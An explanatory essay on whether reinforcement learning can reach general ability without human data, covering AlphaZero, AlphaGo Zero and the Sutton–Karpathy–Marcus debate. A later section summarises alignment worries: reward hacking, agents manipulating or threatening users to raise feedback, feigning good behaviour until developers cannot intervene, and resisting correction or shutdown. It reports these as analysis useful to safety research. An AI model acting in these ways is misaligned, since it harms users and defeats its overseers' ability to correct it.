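# What reinforcement learning from scratch has achieved without human data

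## What training from scratch means and how it works

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes to earn more of it. Nobody has to show it the right action. Most other machine learning trains a system to reproduce examples that people made, such as labelled photographs or written text. In the late 2010s, a few prominent systems used no such examples. One was AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, which began with random moves and learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. Other systems learned first from human records and then from reward. They include AlphaStar, DeepMind's player of the video game StarCraft II, and the language models that now solve hard mathematical problems. Researchers disagree about whether learning from human records first is necessary or just a shortcut.

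The disagreement bears on what a very capable AI would be like. A language model trained on human writing learns human concepts and a good deal about what people approve of and forbid. Developers build on this when they try to make the model behave well. If reward alone can produce general intelligence, a system could become generally intelligent without learning any of this. Its concepts might differ from people's, and any norms it followed would have to come from the reward or its training environment. Rewards are hard to write well. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hypothetical case of a system that is rewarded for making paper clips and converts the whole world into a paper clip factory because its user forgot to rule that out. Earning the reward in a way its designer did not want is called reward hacking.

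### The learning loop

Training runs in steps. At each step the system, called an agent, receives an observation (such as the position of the pieces or the pixels on a screen) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward and a new observation. The agent picks actions using a rule called the policy, written π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in situation s. In modern systems a neural network computes these probabilities, and training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, collectively written θ.

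The agent's aim is the total reward over a whole game or task, which can conflict with the next reward on offer. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) draws the contrast plainly: reward measures immediate performance, and value measures performance in the long run. The value of a situation is the reward the agent can expect from there on if it follows its policy:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s\right]$$

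The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. Murphy illustrates it with a short corridor that has a reward of 1 at one end. With γ = 0, only the move that reaches the reward has any value. With γ = 1, a step away from the goal is worth as much as a step towards it, since the agent can still get there later. With γ = 0.9, the shortest path is the best one.

One common way to turn rewards into a better policy is the policy gradient. If J(θ) is the expected total reward and G_t is the reward collected from step t onwards (leaving out the discount), then

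$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The agent acts many times, and training then shifts the weights so that actions followed by high reward become more probable and actions followed by low reward become less probable. The signal is noisy because a good move in a lost game is penalized as much as the blunder that lost it, and only the average over many games separates the two. Designers reduce the noise by subtracting the value of the situation from the return G_t, so that an action becomes more probable only if the outcome was better than expected.

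This formula uses no human examples. The actions in it are the agent's own, so training can begin from random weights. But the agent learns only from rewards it has already found. If every attempt earns no reward, every G_t is zero and the weights don't change. Rewards that come this rarely are called sparse rewards, and trying actions with unknown results to find them is called exploration. The crudest method is to take a random action every so often.

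People can help by adding hand-designed intermediate rewards, which is called reward shaping. But an agent that earns a bonus for touching a football may, in Murphy's example, learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. A safe form of shaping gives each situation s a score Φ(s) for how promising it looks, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent gains reward by entering a promising situation but loses it on leaving, so going in circles earns nothing extra and the best policy stays the same.

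### Self-play

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as an agent playing copies or past versions of itself. The opponent is always at about the learner's level and improves along with it. This amounts to a curriculum, an order of tasks from easy to hard, that nobody had to design. Self-play also makes sparse reward less of a problem. Two random Go players produce a winner every time, and two random chess players occasionally reach checkmate by accident, so the agent has results to learn from at the start.

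*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero trained from scratch. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Before each training move, the program runs 800 simulated continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and the search has visited little. The number of visits to each move gives a new set of probabilities, usually better than the network's first guess. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the outcome, which is scored +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training moves the network's estimate towards that outcome and its move probabilities towards those from the search. The improved network then plays the next games. This method differs slightly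 from the policy gradient, because the network learns to copy its own search instead of weighting each move by the reward that followed. In both cases, the game result is the only outside feedback.

Self-play does not always produce a stronger player. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that trains only to beat its latest self will move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The sensible target in such a game is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, that means playing each option a third of the time. Designers often train each new version against a pool of past versions so that it does not forget how to beat them.

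### What counts as human data

Human data here means training data that records what people did, said or wrote, such as game replays, videos and text.

Imitation learning trains a policy to predict what a person did in the same situation. Training adjusts the weights to raise log π(a|s) for the action a that the person chose. Unlike the policy gradient, this update uses the human's action and omits the factor G_t, so the policy becomes more likely to do what the person did regardless of the outcome. Tomoyuki Kaneko and Kunihito Hoki used a similar approach to train a shogi program, fitting about a million features of the position so that the program's search would select human experts' moves. An imitator doesn't have to find good moves by chance, but it also learns people's bad habits.

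Pretraining uses far more recorded data, most of it unrelated to the eventual task. A language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a vast body of text, and the result is called a base model. Mathematically, this is also imitation, with the next word as the action, so a base model is already a policy that reinforcement learning can start from.

Human data can also reach an agent through its reward. MineDojo, a research platform built on the video game Minecraft, has a reward model trained on a large collection of videos with matching text. The model scores how well the last few frames of play fit an instruction such as "shear the sheep to obtain wool". An agent trained on that score alone counts here as using human data, even if it never copied a human action, because the score depends on human records.

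Training from scratch means starting from random network weights and using no human data. The definition restricts nothing else, so people may still write the rules, the simulator and the reward, although some researchers argue that these are human knowledge too. For example, Meep, a chess program that Silver and colleagues list among AlphaZero's forerunners, started from random weights, trained by self-play, and won 13 of 15 games against international masters. It meets the definition even though its only information about the board came from features that people had designed.

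Human records used only for measurement do not count as training data either. Silver and colleagues took the twelve most popular human openings from an online database and checked how often AlphaZero had played each during training. The human games did not influence what it learned.

### Measuring distance from a policy, and strength of play

Where a system first imitates people and then learns from reward, the second stage can carry it a long way from human behaviour. The usual measure of that drift is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For a policy π and a reference policy μ in the same situation,

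$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)}$$

The divergence of the trained system's policy π from the human policy μ is zero when the two are the same. Suppose human players choose evenly between two moves, and the trained system plays the first of them 90% of the time. The divergence, with natural logarithms, is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Swapping the two policies gives about 0.51, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is infinite if π sometimes plays a move that μ never plays.

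KL divergence measures the change in behaviour between the two networks, which comparing their weights directly would do poorly. Murphy explains that a small shift in the centre of a narrow bell curve changes its predictions a great deal, while the same shift hardly matters for a wide one. Designers also subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. This penalises the system for every departure from the human-trained policy, so the human data keeps its influence throughout reinforcement learning.

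Playing strength has its own scale, the Elo rating, which came from chess. If player A has rating R_A and player B has R_B, the expected score of A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. A player rated 2800 who meets one rated 2600 has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), about 0.76, or 76 points from 100 games. A lead of 400 points gives 10/11, which is odds of ten to one.

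Ratings are meaningful only within the pool of players that produced them, so a program's rating from matches against other programs does not translate directly into a human one. Draws also distort the scale. A chess program that wins 20 games in 100 and draws the rest scores 60%, which puts it only about 70 points ahead of its opponent even though it never lost. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress their own chess ratings compared with those for shogi or Go.

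### What people still supply

Game programs used to contain a lot of expert knowledge. The 2016–17 versions of Stockfish, the chess program that AlphaZero played in its test matches, evaluated positions using hand-designed features such as pawn structure and king safety. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) arranges the field's methods from heuristics tied to one game to programs that generate their own examples. People still supply quite a lot even for programs that generate their own examples.

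Silver and colleagues state in their abstract that AlphaZero had "no domain knowledge except the game rules", and they list that knowledge in their methods section. The program used the rules to simulate moves in its search, to recognise the end of a game and to score it. The designers also drew on the rules when choosing how to represent positions and moves for the network, and they matched the network's layout to the grid of the board. They scaled the random noise that drives exploration to the typical number of legal moves in each game, and they stopped overlong games of chess and shogi and scored them as draws. Most of the remaining settings came from AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program whose search had been tuned automatically by its designers.

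MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, is often described as learning without the rules, which means that its search doesn't use them. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) explains that AlphaZero's search used the rules to determine the position after each imagined move, the legal moves there, and whether the game was over. MuZero's search relies on a learned model for all three. The actual games still ran in a simulator that applied the rules, gave the program the legal moves in the current position, and reported the result. For chess, the designers also gave the network the last 100 positions instead of the last eight so that it could predict draws correctly, a change that required knowing the drawing rules of chess.

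The table compares these two with three systems of other kinds. The agent in generated worlds is the kind DeepMind trained in XLand, a simulator that creates 3D worlds and goals to pursue in them.

| System | Human data | Rules and simulator | Reward | Curriculum | Design and tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | None | Exact rules, also inside the search | Win, draw or loss | Self-play | Board-shaped network; settings mostly from AlphaGo Zero |
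| MuZero | None | Simulator for real play; learned model inside the search | Game result, or points in Atari video games | Self-play in board games; none in Atari | Network and search settings based on AlphaZero's |
| AlphaStar | Replays of human games | The commercial game itself | Win or loss, plus bonuses for following human strategies | League of past versions and specialised opponents | Network fitted to the game's units and map; limits on speed of action |
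| Agent in generated worlds | None | Hand-built simulator and generator of worlds and goals | Goal reached, as tested by code | Automatic choice of tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard | Network, task space and selection rules designed by people |
| Reasoning language model | Pretraining on human text, often worked solutions too | Usually a set of problems with checkable answers | Correct answer or passed test | Problems chosen and filtered by developers | General-purpose language network; extensive tuning |

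The Chinese company DeepSeek named one of its reasoning models R1-Zero because it applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. But the base model had already learned from a huge body of human text, so R1-Zero did not learn from scratch in the sense that AlphaZero did.

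## Three views on whether machines can do without human data

Researchers disagree about how much it matters that R1-Zero started from human text and AlphaZero did not. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, think human data speeds up learning at first but later limits it. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, think reward carries too little information for machines to learn most of what they need from it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the phrase "from scratch" because people had built a good deal into DeepMind's programs before the programs played a move.

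### Experience is enough, and human data becomes a ceiling

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) finds a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which improves it at first, but then progress levels off. Meanwhile, computation gets cheaper, and eventually a simpler method that can use any amount of it wins. The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton thinks researchers keep making this mistake because they plan as if computing power were constant, which it nearly is over a single project. He identifies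 search and learning as two methods that keep improving with more computation, and argues that developers should build in general methods like these and leave the discoveries to the agent.

"The Bitter Lesson" argues against writing researchers' knowledge into programs by hand. People often cite Sutton's essay as an argument against training on human text, but its examples of success include speech recognisers that learned from huge training sets. A language model could count as another, since it applies one general method to as much text as possible. A case against human data needs the further premise that useful text will run out while computation keeps growing.

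*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes the more ambitious proposal that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving a single end, getting as much reward as possible from an environment. Its example is an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. The agent needs to see and grasp to collect a few pebbles, but to collect a great many it may also have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles and perhaps set up a company to collect them. Nobody rewards these skills directly, but the agent acquires them because the world is complicated and more skill brings in more pebbles. For the same reason, the choice of reward should hardly matter. A squirrel that minimises hunger and a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness both need perception, memory and some idea of what others will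 do.

Part of this is close to a logical truth, since if only an agent with tools can collect the most pebbles, then the agent that collects the most pebbles has tools. Herbert Roitblat complained in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the claim is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that its proponents keep asserting it without specific evidence. That seems a fair criticism of the hypothesis, but the paper also contains a more substantial conjecture, that a powerful agent learning by trial and error in a rich environment will, in practice, acquire these abilities. Silver, Singh and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience this would take, and they accept that someone could construct environments in which learning fails. Their evidence is AlphaZero and agents for video games and robotic grasping, in settings they call far narrower than the natural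 world.

They argue against relying on human data because it contains only what people already do. A large collection of videos of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that interacts with the world can test its own ideas, and find and fill the gaps in its knowledge that matter most at the moment.

The paper's hypothesis allows the agent to learn from people, though. The agent's environment may contain friends, teachers and libraries, and watching others counts as experience. An agent that read books because reading helped it earn reward would fit the hypothesis, but it would also be learning from human records, even if nobody had given it a training set. So reward could be "enough" in the paper's sense while human data remained indispensable.

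By 2025 language models had replaced game-playing agents at the centre of AI research. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) attributes this to the limits of reinforcement learning, which had mastered simulated problems with a single, precisely defined reward but not open-ended problems with many vaguely defined goals. Researchers moved to human text because it covered an enormous range of tasks. In Silver and Sutton's view, the field lost an agent's ability to discover its own knowledge as a result.

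Silver and Sutton expect that ability to matter more over time, because human data has limits. Developers have used up, or soon will, most of the data good enough to improve a strong model. Human data also can't include theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. And an agent that learns to reason from people learns their mistakes too. If it had learned 5,000 years ago, it might have explained physical events by spirits, and 300 years ago it would have thought in Newtonian terms. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton argue that an agent has to do the same or it will only repeat what people already believe.

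Silver and Sutton's most distinctive argument is that rewards should be "grounded", meaning that they measure consequences, such as exam results for a language tutor, resting heart rate for a health assistant or carbon dioxide levels for a climate scientist. Developers commonly train language models on human judgements of an answer, made without seeing what happens when someone acts on it. If an expert scores a cake recipe by reading it, the agent can never learn that a strange-looking recipe is delicious. People can still supply a grounded reward by reporting what happened to them, such as how the cake tasted. The agent would also learn from one continuous stream of experience over months or years, whereas most language models start each conversation afresh.

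These arguments are strong against a system that only imitates, but weaker against one that imitates first and then learns from reward. The paper's own leading example, DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof, is of the second kind. It learned from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians before it generated a hundred million more. This supports the claim that experience can eventually far exceed human data, but it doesn't show whether AlphaProof could have started without any human data.

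Silver and Sutton have each founded a company to pursue the idea. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to use reinforcement learning from "a clean base", without pretraining or human data, to find non-human strategies for problems that people do not yet know how to solve, according to its investor Sequoia Capital's announcement, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Sutton founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, a former student. According to Sequoia's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they want to build agents that keep learning from their own experience "rather than from us", and they consider synthetic data (program-generated training examples) a big mistake. Neither company appears to have published results yet, and Sequoia's statement that Silver "is proving" the approach is an investor's description of work in progress.

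### Human records supply what reward cannot

Karpathy's doubts about pure reinforcement learning come partly from his work at OpenAI in the 2010s. As part of a project called Universe, he worked on an agent that would operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. In an interview with Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), he calls this work far too early. An agent that starts by pressing keys and clicking at random finds so little reward that it will use a vast amount of computation and learn nothing. By 2025 developers were training such agents on top of a language model. Karpathy found these far more competent than the early ones, though still not good enough to do an employee's work.

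Reinforcement learning depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds at the start. Suppose a task takes ten correct actions in a row and each step offers 20 choices. A random agent succeeds once in 20¹⁰ attempts, or about one in ten trillion. If pretraining on human data has taught the agent to pick the right action half the time, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, which gives reinforcement learning enough rewards to learn from. The human data need not contain a solution to the task.

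Patel, who had interviewed Sutton for another episode, *Richard Sutton*, argued to Karpathy on Sutton's behalf that animals manage without pretraining. An animal, he said, has no labels or language, finds itself in the world, and works out what is going on. Karpathy answered that animals do not start from scratch either. A zebra runs after its mother a few minutes after birth, far too soon to have learned this by trial and error. Evolution produced that ability over a very long time, and nobody knows how to repeat the process on a computer. Karpathy sees predicting internet text as a more feasible substitute that gets a system to a comparable starting point. In a post that MarketNews republished, he calls it "our crappy evolution" and describes it as one candidate solution to the cold start problem.

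Patel objected to the comparison between evolution and pretraining. Human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must mostly provide a way of learning, whereas pretraining provides knowledge. Karpathy partly agrees. He thinks a model picks up facts during pretraining and also develops general procedures for spotting and continuing patterns, which let it learn from the material in its context. In his view, only the procedures resemble what evolution provides. The facts may even do harm, because current models rely on them and perform poorly on problems unlike what exists on the internet. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

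This brings Karpathy closer to Sutton than the labels suggest. Both believe that relying on what people have written makes a system worse at going beyond it. Karpathy claims only that human text is the one practical way to get started with today's technology. He says he would be delighted by a single algorithm that learned everything for itself, but he isn't sure one exists. He has not shown that such an algorithm is impossible, and a rich enough simulator or a better method of exploration might solve the cold start without human text.

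LeCun's argument rests on how much information each kind of learning provides. In a 2016 lecture, he compared intelligence to a cake. Learning to predict what one observes, without labels or rewards, is the bulk of the cake, learning from labelled examples is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. A chess game, for example, ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so dozens of moves yield at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of feedback. A learner that predicts video gets far more feedback from every second of it.

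LeCun's learner doesn't need to observe people, however. A robot's camera can record falling objects, for example, without recording anything people said or chose to do. His argument is against relying mainly on reward for learning, and it supports human data only indirectly, because people produced so much of the video and text that is easy to collect. Silver, Singh and colleagues write that prediction alone gives no rule for choosing actions, but that an agent whose goal is reward can learn to predict its observations as a means to that goal. Such an agent would do most of its learning by prediction, as LeCun wants, and could still do it without human data.

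Conventions are harder to learn from reward. Suppose two drivers each receive 1 if they keep to the same side of the road and 0 if they don't. "Everyone keeps left" and "everyone keeps right" are both equilibria with equal reward. Agents that practise with copies of themselves will settle on one more or less by chance, and no further practice will reveal which side people drive on in France. The same is true of what a word means, or what counts as a polite refusal. These facts exist only in other people's behaviour, so an agent has to learn them from records of people or by interacting with them.

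Silver, Singh and colleagues note that games that are not purely competitive can have more than one equilibrium, and they propose that an agent should maximise its reward among the people and other agents it actually meets, learning their habits as it learns anything else about its surroundings. In principle this works for driving and for language. An agent that understands a shout of "danger" avoids losses, and one that can negotiate for food eats more. In practice, AlphaZero needed millions of games against itself, and people will not hold millions of conversations with an agent that does not yet know any words. Records let the agent learn from people without taking up their time.

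### Nothing is learned from scratch

Marcus published *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* in 2018, soon after DeepMind described its Go program AlphaGo Zero as learning "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. He pointed out that researchers had drawn on decades of work on game programs to write its tree search, the procedure for looking ahead through possible moves. They also supplied the rules and chose a type of network that suits a board. Marcus concluded that effective learning needs a good deal of innate machinery, and he listed candidates for more general AI, including ways to represent objects, places, paths and causes.

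Sutton's essay of the following year does not mention Marcus, but it contains an answer to him. Sutton wants people to build in methods like search, which are general and improve with computation. He wants them to leave out simple ways of thinking about space, objects, other agents and symmetries, which almost directly contradicts Marcus's list. Both men can take AlphaGo Zero as support, Marcus because it depends on built-in search, and Sutton because it dropped human Go knowledge and kept only the search.

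Sutton's own examples don't entirely support his view. He counts modern image recognition among the successes of general methods, and he mentions that its networks use convolution and certain kinds of invariance. Convolution applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image, so the network doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in the left and right corners. People built this spatial symmetry into the networks. Sutton could correctly reply that it is a small amount of structure compared with what earlier vision systems contained, but then the disagreement is about how much structure to build in and what kind.

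*Reward is enough* accepts that some knowledge has to come before experience, through evolution in animals and through design in machines. A newborn gazelle, for example, may need to flee from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. Silver, Singh and colleagues expect the share of this prior knowledge to shrink as environments become richer and agents live longer, because nobody can prepare an agent in advance for everything it might meet.

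A program with hand-written rules and search can still start from scratch as defined earlier, so none of this shows that a machine needs human data. Marcus's point is about what we can conclude when such a program succeeds. A Go program has exact rules, a full view of the board and as much practice as its owners can pay for. If its success depended on those conditions and on its designers' choices, that success is weak evidence about medicine or politics, where nobody can write down the rules and practice can harm people.

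### Where the agent would get its goals

An agent that learns without human data also learns without the norms that human data contains. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to give human-friendly motives to reinforcement learning agents, sharply criticizes Silver and Sutton on this point in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees with them that reinforcement learning agents will one day outdo people, but he objects to their plan for what the agents would want.

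Byrnes contrasts two ways that systems learn from watching people. Pretraining turns observation directly into behaviour, so a model that reads many polite letters writes polite letters. A reinforcement learning agent treats what it observes as information. In Byrnes's example, an agent that sees someone queue and get ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream. It will queue if ice cream serves its goals, but it does not come to feel that one ought to queue. Most people do feel some pull to do so, which Byrnes attributes to social drives in the brain's reward system. Nobody yet understands these drives well enough to copy them. In Byrnes's view, an agent with neither human text nor human drives would cooperate when doing so served its goals, and would only pretend to be kind.

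If Byrnes is right, human data has given language models some decent behaviour with almost no extra effort. He adds, however, that in 2025 reinforcement learning on top of pretraining already seemed to him to be producing small but growing amounts of callous behaviour.

Silver and Sutton see that an agent pursuing one fixed signal would be hard to steer. They propose a reward that adapts to the user. Someone asks for help with fitness, and a neural network turns measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken into a reward for the agent. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the network accordingly. This makes two nested optimisation problems. In a simple version, the reward is a weighted sum of signals x₁, x₂ and so on, with coefficients w. The inner process finds the policy π_w that earns the most of that reward, and the outer process looks for the coefficients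 that please the user most:

$$\max_w \; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{user feedback} \mid \pi_w\right], \qquad \pi_w = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \sum_i w_i\, x_{i,t}\Big]$$

Silver and Sutton's proposal still uses human data, because user feedback trains the reward. They acknowledge this, saying that a small amount of human data would guide a large amount of autonomous learning. They hope people can correct a bad reward as they go. In Bostrom's paper clip example, signs of human concern would change the reward before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when someone exploits them, but they concede that it offers no guarantees.

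Byrnes finds a way for the agent to cheat in each example. An agent that earns reward for the user's steps could clip the step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise forever. An agent that earns reward for a Spanish exam five years away could steal money in the meantime to hire tutors or bribe the examiner. Adjusting the coefficients doesn't help if every setting gives a capable agent a motive like this, and he calls the range of options a "100-dimensional snake pit". Making user feedback the real goal doesn't help either, because an agent can improve its feedback by threatening or manipulating the user.

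Silver addressed the worry in a podcast that Byrnes quotes, arguing that an agent whose overall goal is human well-being would notice people's distress and shift to a different mix of signals. He added that an enormous amount of research remains to be done. Byrnes replies that nobody knows how to write "human well-being" as a reward, and that an agent can tamper with distress signals too.

Both sides accept that correction works on today's systems. When an agent in a boat-racing game spun in circles to collect points, its developers could change the reward. Byrnes expects this to stop working once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction, since being switched off or edited would interfere with whatever it is trying to do. It might then behave well until the developers could no longer intervene. Even a perfect reward would leave a second problem. The agent chooses between plans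 using its learned estimate of value, which can be wrong about plans it has never tried. Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug because they judge the plan by their present values, even though the drug would be intensely rewarding. An agent could protect a mistaken goal from its developers in the same way.

One reader on the Alignment Forum pushed back on some of this, suggesting that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway before they can reach extreme capabilities, so the tools for safety would be available by the time systems became dangerous. Another replied that patching usually produces a system that behaves well in every tested case but fails in the first untested one. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, because some very capable people are also kind.

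His argument relies on imagined cases and assumes an agent strong enough to overpower its user. That assumption is fair when applied to Silver and Sutton, whose paper anticipates superhuman agents acting on their own over months or years. They acknowledge that people would have fewer chances to intervene, and that such agents might be harder to interpret because they would think less like humans. Rewarding only short-term results would remove much of the motive for long schemes, but it would also remove the long-term planning that makes the proposal attractive.

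### Six questions that separate the views

Experiments can test much of what the three camps believe about learning, though they can't yet settle how a superhuman agent would treat people. The camps' disagreements reduce to six questions.

1. In games where self-play works well, do human examples make the final program stronger or weaker? If human data is a ceiling, programs that never saw it should pull ahead.
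2. When random actions almost never earn a reward, can anything except human examples get learning started? Karpathy's argument depends heavily on the answer.
3. Can an agent that has practised only with copies of itself cooperate and talk with people, or does it need records of their conventions?
4. Does reward produce general ability if the training worlds are varied enough, as the pebble example implies?
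5. When reinforcement learning improves a language model's reasoning, does it create new abilities or make better use of those that pretraining put there?
6. How much of the success of systems without human data is due to the people who designed their rules, simulators, search methods and rewards? Marcus would expect a large share, and Sutton a share that shrinks as computation grows.

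## Chess, Go and Stratego with and without human games

Board games are the easiest place to test whether human examples make the final program stronger. The rules define the reward exactly, and random play reaches it often enough for a program to learn from it. DeepMind also trained versions of one Go program with and without human games within about two years, which is close to a controlled experiment.

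AlphaGo started from human games. One neural network, the policy network, learned to predict the moves of strong amateurs on an online server, then improved by policy-gradient training against earlier versions of itself. A second, the value network, learned to predict the winner from any position, using games the policy network had played against itself. During a match, the program searched possible continuations, using the policy network to choose which moves to examine and the value network to help judge the resulting positions. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

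Even then it wasn't clear what the human games contributed. Silver, Huang and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016) that after reinforcement learning, the policy network won more than 80% of its games against the version trained only to imitate human moves. Yet the full program played better when the imitative version guided its search. They suspected this was because people consider a varied handful of promising moves, which gives the search alternatives to compare, whereas reinforcement learning had concentrated on a single best move.

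AlphaGo Zero, the next program, used no human games. In its announcement, DeepMind (2017) gave the practical reason that human knowledge may be "too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable" for some problems.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes the training loop that AlphaZero later used. A single network takes a position s and outputs move probabilities p and an estimate v of the result, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

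The program improves on the network's first guess with a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The tree begins at the current position and grows with each simulation. For every move a in the tree, the program records the number of visits N, the average value Q of the positions it has reached through that move, and the probability P that the network gave the move at first glance. Each simulation walks down the tree and at every position takes the move that maximises

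$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Q is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. The other term is a bonus for moves to which the network gives a high probability, and it shrinks as the search visits a move more often. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose a position offers three moves, the search has already run nine simulations from it, and c is 1. The square root of nine is three, so the scores are:

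| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 3/7 = 0.26 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.3 × 3/3 = 0.30 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.1 × 3/2 = 0.15 | −0.05 |

The next simulation tries B, even though the network initially favoured A. It follows the same rule until it reaches a position that is new to the tree, which the network then evaluates. Suppose the value is +0.60 for the player choosing between A, B and C. (On the opponent's turns, the program flips the sign, because a good position for one side is bad for the other.) B's average rises from 0.30 to (2 × 0.30 + 0.60)/3 = 0.40, its visit count rises to three, and the next simulation starts again from the choice between A, B and C.

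AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Imagine that by the end 7% of the visits in the example have gone to A, 92% to B and 1% to C. These shares, written π, are the target for p, and the result of the game, z, is the target for v. Training reduces the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

If the network valued the position at 0.1 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The middle term compares the search's move probabilities of 7%, 92% and 1% with the network's 60%, 30% and 10%. It comes to 1.17 and would fall to 0.31 if the network matched the search exactly. The last term penalizes large weights.

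Each improved network makes the next search stronger. The rules give the true result at the end of each game, which keeps this loop from reinforcing its own errors. In effect, the network first learns to judge positions near the end of a game, and searches that reach those positions then produce useful values for earlier ones.

The training loop also needs variety, so before each training move the program mixes random noise, with a weight of one quarter, into the network's probabilities for the current position. This means the search may try any legal move. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks moves at random in proportion to how often the search visited them, instead of always playing the most visited move.

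AlphaZero slightly simplified AlphaGo Zero's training. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network generated training games only after winning more than 55% of 400 test games against the best network so far, while AlphaZero updated a single network continually. AlphaGo Zero also trained on rotated and reflected boards. AlphaZero dropped this because the rules of chess are not symmetric. Pawns move in only one direction, and castling differs on the two sides.

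### What the human games were worth

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict moves in amateur games and built a similar search-based player around it. This player was stronger at first, but the self-play version overtook it within 24 hours of training and ended up much stronger.

The imitator remained better at predicting human moves. Shown positions from professional games, it gave the highest probability to the professional's actual move 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for the network that had trained for three days by self-play. Yet the self-play network was the stronger player, so accuracy at predicting expert moves is a poor guide to strength once a program can look ahead. Both networks also estimated who would win the professionals' games. The published table gives the self-play network the smaller error, 0.177 against 0.207, although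 a sentence in the author manuscript reverses this.

This experiment holds the network's design constant, but it compares self-play with training only to imitate human games. A developer who had human games would be unlikely to stop at imitation, so the more useful comparison is between two programs that both train by self-play, one starting from random weights and the other from a network already trained on human games.

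The closest comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which used AlphaGo Zero's network design, learning algorithm and search, but began with human games. In January 2017 it won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero then beat it by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and AlphaGo Master 4,858, a gap that corresponds to an expected score of about 87 points from 100 games, close to the actual result.

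The human games may have limited AlphaGo Master's strength, but so may its hand-designed descriptions of the position, or the fast simulated games with hand-designed move rules that it partly relied on to judge positions. Its 60 straight wins show that starting from human games did not limit it to human level.

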